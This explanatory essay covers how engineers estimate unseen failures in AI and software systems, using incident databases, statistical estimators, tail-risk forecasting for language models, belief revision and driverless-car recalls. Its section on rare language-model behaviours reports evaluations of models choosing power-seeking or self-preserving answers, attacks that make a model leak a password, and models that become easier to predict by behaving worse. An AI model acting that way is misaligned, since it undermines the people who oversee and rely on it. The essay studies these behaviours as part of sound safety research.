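Once a fix works, its test will pass every time, and someone will eventually wonder why the team still runs it. The invented hospital lost its check on film height this way, and Anthropic's engineers removed their workaround too early. A note beside each test would help with both problems if it recorded the incident, the suspected cause and the conditions for removing the test.

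A test can also remain in use after it stops detecting the failure. If engineers train a model on the test cases, a pass may mean only that the model has learned those cases. If the company changes its software, the test may no longer recreate the situation that caused the failure. Teams can check for this second problem by occasionally running the test on an old version of the model that is known to fail. If the old version passes, the test no longer detects the failure.

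The best-known studies of organisational forgetting concern production. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied shipyards that built the same type of cargo ship during the Second World War. It found that what a yard learned from building ships faded rapidly. Yards that opened later started out more productive, apparently because they had learned from the others, but once running they did not seem to benefit from what other yards were learning. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better records and found much slower forgetting. Skill at welding hulls is only loosely related to knowing why a safeguard exists, so the exact rates matter less here than whether experience passes between organisations at all.

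### Learning from other organisations' failures

The AI Incident Database records events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, so that others can learn from them. Members of the public submit published reports, mostly from the news, and editors review them. McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* introduced the database in 2021, with aviation as the model. McGregor argued that companies building AI had no shared record of their failures and so repeated the same mistakes.

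The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models classify about 1,000 AI-related news events a day as incidents if they caused harm, hazards if they plausibly could, and unrelated otherwise. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor captures only a subset of incidents and hazards, and that the reports are not independently verified. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a failure that returns to the news after a month can look like a new one.

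Both collections depend on what journalists choose to cover. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. They note that the press favours surprising or controversial events, that nearly all the reports are in English, and that a handful of people, most of them editors of the database, have submitted hundreds of reports each. An assistant that gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice is unlikely to appear in either collection.

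News reports also seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. The editors tried to obtain this detail by tagging official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this tag, but only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. In those five, the companies promised to improve but said nothing specific about what they had learned.

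Incident labels are also incomplete. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes one scheme that classifies entries by the harm done and another that focuses on technical causes. At the time, the harm scheme covered 214 of more than 750 incidents. Engineers can't design a test from a harm label such as "financial loss", though regulators can use it to count victims.

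Establishing whether the same failures recur across companies is harder than McGregor's argument implies. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes and 44 involving scams, nearly all of which used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). Similar harms keep happening, but two cars that hit parked fire engines may have been running different software and failed for different reasons. We also can't judge much about safety from 41 crashes without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

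The database calls a repeat a "variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as an event with causes, harms and system features similar to those of an earlier incident. The paper proposes software that links new reports to old incidents with a similar meaning. These links could save editors time, but two reports can read alike even when the causes differ. To show that one company had failed to learn from another's failure, a researcher would need to know the technical cause of both failures and have evidence that the second company could have known about the earlier one.

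Kumar and colleagues' registry contains more detail about how agents fail, but it also records only what people chose to publish. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises that figure to 40%. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether the safeguards held, so an engineer can't use those records to find out which safeguards work. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating any of the counts as failure rates and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

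People can learn more from public reports when someone has the power to investigate. Richards and colleagues mention a 2022 study of the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle, which found 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. Its author could identify them because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings.

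## Estimating how much has not been seen

The share of recorded incidents that repeat earlier ones can help a team judge how many kinds of failure it has not yet seen. If nearly every new incident resembles an old one, the team has probably seen most of the failures its users run into, but more new kinds are likely to follow if many incidents are the first of their kind. Statisticians have several ways to turn this pattern into a numerical estimate.

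### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose a team has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them into 28 kinds. Ten kinds have occurred once, six twice and four three times. The other eight have occurred at least ten times each and account for the remaining 166 incidents.

The obvious estimate of a kind's probability is its share of the record. But these shares add up to 100%, so they leave nothing for kinds that have not occurred, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is

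(kinds seen exactly once)/(incidents) = 10/200 = 5%.

We can see why by removing each incident from the record in turn and checking whether the other 199 include one of the same kind. For ten of the 200 incidents, they don't, so 5% of the incidents would have been of a new kind if they had come last.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let *p*_j be the probability that an incident is of kind *j*. The chance that this kind is absent from *n* incidents and then appears in the next one is *p*_j(1 − *p*_j)ⁿ. Adding up all kinds, the chance that the next incident is new is

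Σ_j *p*_j(1 − *p*_j)ⁿ.

The chance that kind *j* appears exactly once in *n* incidents is *n* *p*_j(1 − *p*_j)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the *n* could be the one. The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by *n*, is therefore

Σ_j *p*_j(1 − *p*_j)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only in the exponent. On average the estimate is too high, but by at most 1/*n*, which is half a percentage point here.

Chance variation matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/*n*. With 200 incidents, the typical error would then be 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The error is usually nearer two points when a record has as few kinds of incident that appear only once as this one does.

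The estimate can also be badly wrong in relative terms. It would be zero if every kind of failure in the record had occurred at least twice, even though a kind that causes one incident in 200 has a 37% chance of not having appeared so far. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator avoids this problem without assuming something about how common the different kinds are.

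A 5% chance of something new does not reveal how many new kinds exist. There could be ten that each cause one incident in 200, or 5,000 that each cause one in 100,000. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes two methods that go further. Chao's estimator compares the number of kinds seen once with the number seen twice. In its simplest form, it gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds:

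10²/(2 · 6) ≈ 8.

The Good-Toulmin estimator predicts how many new kinds will turn up if the team keeps recording. If *t* is the number of future incidents divided by the number so far, and Φ_k is the number of kinds seen *k* times, the prediction is

*t*Φ₁ − *t*²Φ₂ + *t*³Φ₃ − …

For 100 more incidents, *t* is 0.5, and the formula gives 5 − 1.5 + 0.5, or about four new kinds. For 600 more, *t* is 3, and the first three terms are 30, −54 and 108. Later terms are even larger, so the result is useless. Without corrections, the formula works only until the record has roughly doubled.

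All these methods treat incidents as independent draws. If 30 users report the same outage, the team should count it as one incident, because counting the repeats would make the record look more complete than it is.

### Comparing two search teams

Before release there may be no incidents to count, but a company can ask two teams to search for failure modes separately, then compare their lists to estimate the total number. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

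Suppose team A finds 40 failure modes, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all failure modes, its 30 finds are 30% of the total, so the total is

40 · 30/12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither has seen.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the true total is 100, chance could easily produce an overlap of 8 or 16 instead of 12, and the estimate would then be 150 or 75. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded descriptions refer to the same failure mode.

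A larger error arises when both teams look in the same places. Suppose the system has 200 failure modes, 60 easy to find and 140 hard. Team A finds 30 easy ones and 10 hard ones, and team B finds 24 and 6. Even if neither team influences the other, they should have about 30 · 24/60 = 12 easy ones in common, and probably no hard ones. The counts are the same as before, so the company again estimates a total of 100 and concludes that 42 failure modes remain to be found, when 142 do.

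In general, if both teams find a given failure mode with the same probability θ, and θ varies from one failure mode to another, the estimate comes out near

*N* · (average of θ)²/(average of θ²),

where *N* is the true total. The fraction is never more than 1, and it shrinks as the failure modes become more unequal. In the extreme case, θ is zero for some of them. If both teams test a chatbot only in English, a failure that occurs only in Thai has no effect on either list or on the estimate.

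*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Engineers sometimes run several versions together so that the others can outvote one version's mistake. In experiments this improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

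A company can reduce the problem by choosing teams with different skills, such as radiologists and software engineers. But if the teams divide the work, the estimate is too high. With only four failure modes in common, the estimated total would be 300.

### How reliability grows as engineers fix faults

The calculations so far assume that the set of failures stays the same, but engineers usually repair what they find. Reliability growth models account for these repairs. They assume that engineers fix each fault when it appears, and use the running times between successive failures to estimate how long the program will run before it fails again.

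Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command-and-control system:

| Failures so far | Total running time on test | Estimated average time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first and last rows, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

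The reason is that frequent faults show themselves first. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−λ*t*), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is

λe^(−λ*t*).

Frequent faults contribute little to the expected failure rate after testing because engineers have almost certainly removed them, and extremely rare faults contribute little because they seldom occur. Faults that occur at a rate of λ = 1/*t*, where *t* is the total testing time, contribute the most, at 0.37/*t* each. Engineers have to double the total testing time to halve this maximum.

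Some faults are too rare to find by testing. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. If 5,000 customers use the same program continuously, each of those faults will cause about one error a year.

No single reliability growth model works for every program, but engineers can decide which to trust by comparing several models' past predictions with what happened. The predictions are reliable only if the tests resemble real use. Most of the models also assume that every repair succeeds, or that the effects of failed repairs average out. In some large systems, reliability eventually stopped improving because a repair was as likely to add a fault as to remove one. Retraining a machine-learning model also risks adding new faults while removing old ones.

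### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Some systems need to be far more reliable than these methods can show. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

They ask what a team can conclude from *t*₀ hours of testing without any failure. If the team starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program runs for a further *t* hours without failing is

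*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. An even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The rule of three requires three billion hours. The same calculation applies to carmakers who want to prove safety from mileage alone.

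Could other evidence fill the gap? Littlewood and Strigini consider several kinds:

- **Prior belief.** To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million, a team essentially has to believe it before the test begins.
- **A successful development method.** If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable products and no failures, the chance that the next one is also good enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again assuming no earlier opinion. After 20 successes, there is still a 4.5% chance that the next product falls short.
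- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these helps, but not enough to reach the required level. This does not mean that extremely reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly had less than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using them, while an airline needs to know how reliable its software is before carrying passengers.

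Aviation regulators accepted that nobody could demonstrate such numbers for software and asked for good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar avionics guidance, which leaves out methods for predicting software reliability from development data because nobody could trust the results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection.

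A popular chatbot can accumulate a billion uses in days, which no aircraft can do. But those uses involve real people, and a record with no known failures is evidence only about failures that someone would have noticed.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Most of these methods record only whether a failure happened. Engineers can often measure how close a language model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one in 1,000 chance of complying, because its output is partly random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that did not occur in testing.

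For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the query produces a particular unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, shows that the highest values of many different quantities follow one of a few patterns. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume, the share *S* of queries with scores above ψ satisfies

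ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

for high scores. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest expected score by the same amount.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a test of 1,000 queries:

| Share of queries with a higher score | Score | Chance that such a query triggers the failure | Source |
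|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

If the team ran each of the 1,000 queries once, it would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that, among 100,000 queries, the worst one will trigger the failure about one time in five.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and tested the forecasts on far larger sets. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of those models without safety training. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers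 of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the single worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Some very large misses raise this average, since 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for those from the normal distribution.

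Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

They also tested whether standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. On individual questions, the line's forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the normal distribution's by 12. When no instruction had yet produced a majority of bad answers, the line's forecasts were off by 14 points and the normal distribution's by 18. When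 they combined answers to several questions, the two methods did about equally well.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiments do not show what happens when users change. Like the replay forecasts, the method requires someone to specify the behaviour in advance, so it cannot discover unknown unknowns.

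### When the tail has a different shape

The straight line is the weakest part of the method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error into three parts. The first is chance variation in the highest scores, which tends to make forecasts too high when the line is fitted to only ten points. The second arises if the true scores follow a curve instead of a line. The third arises if deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test happened to miss.

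That last error always makes the forecast too low, and a better formula can't remove it if the common inputs contain no information about the rare ones. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually included none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually included at least one.

The forecasts also failed on real user messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from very small to medium-sized.

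Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model until its worst failures fall on the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made leaks much rarer. The training needs careful limits, because a model can become easier to predict by behaving worse. When they removed a restriction that discouraged riskier behaviour, the forecasts still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. They have tested the approach only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

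*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 309 harmful requests, each worded 25 ways. Forecasts from a test on 30% of the 7,725 prompts closely matched the outcomes of a simulated deployment on the other 70%. But the prompts were split at random, so almost every request in the deployment set also appeared in the test set in other words. The experiment does not show how well the method would handle a new kind of request.

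Other researchers try to produce the rare event instead of extrapolating to it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They periodically shift sampling towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the failure, and correct for this when they calculate its probability. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

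Researchers also need a fair way to compare the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A team could then choose its estimation method based on how much worse it would be to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

### Reserving probability for the undescribed

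Even a good estimate of the chance of something new leaves a team with the problem of how to change its other beliefs when the new thing arrives. The standard rule for changing beliefs is Bayesian updating. After learning that *A* is true, a person's probability for *B* should become

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*)/P(*A*).

This rule moves probability among outcomes that the person has already described. If the hospital's engineers suspect three possible causes of a missed diagnosis, evidence can shift their belief among those three under this rule, but not to a fourth they have not thought of.

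One remedy is to add an outcome called "something else" and reserve some probability for it. The engineers could use the Good-Turing estimate to decide how much. With the record of 200 incidents, they might give 5% to a cause they have never seen.

The catch-all is hard to use once evidence comes in. To update on a strange pattern in the missed films, the engineers need to know how likely that pattern would be if the cause were "something else". They cannot know this because they have not described the something else. A more basic problem, according to Steele and Stefánsson (2021) in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, is that "none of the above" makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, and people who are unaware of some possibilities do not have access to that set. Steele and Stefánsson accept that a person may believe in a vague "something else", but they see no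 clear reason why a rational person must.

Economists and philosophers who study unawareness start by distinguishing between rejecting an idea and never having had it. An engineer has to consider a cause before she can give it zero probability. If she is unaware of the cause, she has no belief about it and can't form one until she becomes aware of it.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this moment. When people become aware of a new possibility, they should take its probability proportionally from all the old ones. For any two old possibilities *A* and *B*,

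P_new(*A*)/P_new(*B*) = P_old(*A*)/P_old(*B*).

Suppose the hospital's X-ray model misses several collapsed lungs in one month. The engineers think there is a single cause and consider three candidates. Then someone suggests that a software update may be trimming the films, and the engineers give this idea a probability of 40%. Each of the three old causes keeps 60% of its earlier probability.

| Cause | Before | After the new idea | If they had ruled out the scanner instead |
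|---|---|---|---|
| Very small collapses | 50% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Patients lying down | 30% | 18% | 37.5% |
| Portable scanner | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Software update | Not considered | 40% | Not considered |

The last column shows why the method is called reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary updating, the engineers eliminate a possibility and divide its probability among the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. In reverse Bayesianism, they add a possibility and take its probability from the others in the same proportion. In both cases, small collapses stay five thirds as likely as patients lying down.

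The rule does not determine the 40%, and the engineers could just as well have chosen 5% or 80%. If they had reserved some probability for a catch-all, they could have given a new idea no more than that amount unless they also reconsidered the evidence. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their theory to people who expect to discover something they cannot yet imagine, and so have beliefs about how likely that is.

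*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) connects reverse Bayesianism with sampling problems like the one Good and Turing studied. This rule requires the relative probabilities of the earlier kinds of object to stay the same when a sample produces a new kind. It suits an incident log well if a new kind of failure carries no information about the old ones.

### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

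Steele and Stefánsson argue that new ideas often do carry such information. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and he concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He had not thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. The ratio between two possibilities he was already aware of has changed without any irrationality on his part.

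The same can happen at the hospital. Suppose the missed diagnoses began the week the portable scanner arrived, and the engineers think the scanner is three times as likely to be faulty as sound. They then realise that the software update, which they had never considered as a cause, arrived the same week. The timing now has another explanation, so they should suspect the scanner less, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at three to one.

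In both cases the new possibility can be true together with either of the old ones, whereas the causes in the earlier table excluded one another. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible for possibilities that exclude one another, and point out that Karni and Vierø's model deals with such cases.

In another of their examples, the person adds nothing to the list and only divides it more finely. Someone is wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. She realises that its language could be easy or difficult, and thinks this cinema's owner would choose a film with easy language. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, she now thinks a thriller is more likely.

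Defenders can reply that these people first become aware of a possibility, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learn something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a theory in which beliefs after a discovery can reflect both growing awareness and conventional updating. It also accepts that becoming aware of something is often informative in itself. Steele and Stefánsson consider the two-step reply artificial, because the man with the suspicious mind receives no further evidence to justify a second step.

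The engineers can at least carry out the two-step version. They can go back to what they believed before the missed diagnoses began, add the update as a possible cause, and then take the timing into account again. The ratio changes in the second step because the timing is weaker evidence against the scanner than it first seemed. This works only if they remember which evidence made them suspect the scanner.

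Other responses change the theory. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the change in what a person can think about from the assignment of probabilities. Roussos argues that philosophers need a theory of that change before they can judge rules for assigning probabilities, such as reverse Bayesianism.

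Steele and Stefánsson also test a weaker rule, that people's old probabilities should return unchanged if they temporarily ignore the new possibilities. This rule fails in the film example too, and they leave open whether it always holds when someone adds a new item to the list. They conclude that no general rule identifies which beliefs should stay the same after a discovery. A team that finds a new failure mode therefore has to check whether it explains any evidence the team had attributed to something else.

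### Harm, categories and changing conditions

The Good-Turing and capture-recapture estimates measure how often new failures occur or how many kinds there are, not how much harm they do. Suppose that 5% of incidents are of new kinds and that familiar incidents cost $1,000 each. If the new kinds cost the same, they cause 5% of the damage. If one in 100 of the new incidents costs $10 million and the rest still cost $1,000, they cause about 84%. A team cannot tell these cases apart from its record of past incidents, so it needs some other reason to believe that the next new kind of failure will be inexpensive, such as a limit on what the system is allowed to do.

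The results also depend on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. ProbeAgent's 961 failures, for example, formed either 505 groups or 23, depending on the setting. With 505 groups, at least 49 must contain exactly one failure, so the Good-Turing estimate is at least 5%. With 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures, at most 21 can contain exactly one, so the estimate is at most about 2%. Neither figure is a real forecast, because ProbeAgent chose its tests deliberately instead of drawing them at random. But the example shows that a team can halve its estimate by merging categories, without learning anything about the system.

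All the forecasts assume that future inputs and the future model will resemble today's. A team can check whether this assumption held in the past by splitting its incident record by date. If nine kinds of incident occur exactly once in the first 150, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is a new kind is 6%, so about three of the next 50 should be new kinds. If 12 of them are new kinds, conditions have probably changed, perhaps because the team retrained the model or a new group of users arrived. The check cannot detect future changes, and it is least useful against deliberate misuse, because attackers who learn which requests fail will try different ones.

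## Automated driving as a worked case

US regulators publish recall reports and crash records for driverless cars, so outsiders can follow some failures from the first event to the repair, and sometimes see them recur. Carmakers also have a safety standard that sorts situations by whether anyone has thought of them.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

An automated car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. For example, its camera may miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards of this type. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These occur when the specification omits something the car needs to do, such as obeying a police officer's hand signals, or when the system performs a required task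 too poorly.

The standard deals in scenarios, which Ansys, a maker of simulation software, describes as stories about situations a vehicle might encounter. Crossing known and unknown with hazardous and not hazardous gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a listed scenario that the car handles safely | Area 2: a listed scenario in which the car may cause harm |
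| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unlisted scenario that the car would handle safely | Area 3: an unlisted scenario in which the car may cause harm |

To shrink Area 2, engineers look for conditions that could trigger a known hazard, such as heavy rain or a driver misusing a feature. They then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. ISO sets out separate checks for sensing, planning and the controls that move the car, followed by a check of the whole system.

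Nobody can write a test for a particular scenario in Area 3, so engineers explore by driving long distances on ordinary roads, randomising simulations and combining unusual conditions. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves to Area 2, and a successful repair moves it to Area 1.

The standard requires the company to set its own acceptance criteria for how much risk may remain, estimate the risk from unknown scenarios and decide whether to recommend release. It does not require proof that Area 3 is empty. After release, the company has to keep watching for problems and resolve them.

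A low average risk is not enough, however. *ISO 21434 之 标准解读*, a set of Chinese notes that quotes the standard, lists as a second condition that no known scenario may expose particular road users to unreasonable risk. A company therefore can't excuse a known danger to schoolchildren by pointing to fewer crashes overall.

The four areas have no separate place for an unknown known. A hazard that a school district has filmed but the engineers have not heard about would fall in Area 3, although the engineers could move it to Area 2 by calling the district.

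### How many miles would prove a low death rate?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The starting point was the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse requires

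3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, which matches the RAND figure in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

One death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

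Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has since driven almost all of the 275 million miles, mostly as a commercial service. Its safety page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This still doesn't complete RAND's demonstration, because one person died in January 2025 when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

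The software also changed many times over those miles, and strictly speaking, any update that could affect safety restarts the count. One release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and its successor began replacing it on 5 November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so that release drove roughly 14 million miles. If nobody died, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the human rate.

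### What Waymo's crash results show

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they give much stronger evidence. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
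| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, still roughly 85% fewer than for human drivers.

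The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

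The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found a smaller but still large reduction. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', but it was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

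IIHS's figure and Waymo's differ partly because they count different kinds of crashes, and police-reportable crashes include many without injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early Waymo study that shows the same pattern. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they have driven most. They show much less about freeways, because the human benchmark excludes them. They also don't measure failures without a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine.

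### Cruise: the right response to the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's engineers had planned for the car to stay where it was after some types of collision and clear the lane after others. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misidentified the impact as a side collision, which triggered the maneuver to pull over. The software had no adequate response for a case in which it misidentified where the car was hit and a person was trapped underneath.

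Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would stay still in such cases. It estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such crash, far more than Cruise had driven. Realistically, the company could have found this failure in advance only by imagining it or producing it in simulation.

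Nobody learned whether the repair worked in regular service. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, left out the dragging.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

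American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo had listed this situation, and its cars stopped or slowed down for it, but after a software release dated 20 August 2025, some of them drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software already had features to keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including buses. These features had not caused this problem before the August release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions could trigger the features while the car was waiting for a school bus. The software could then determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to get out of the way.

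The first event Waymo later traced to this fault took place on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out an urgent repair, which it installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after the repair was complete, it decided to recall the software. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

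When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it had heard about one incident but thought earlier, similar ones were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, was better able to count such incidents because its buses carried cameras. By 24 November, the district had documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, according to an email from Topka, NHTSA's director of defect investigations.

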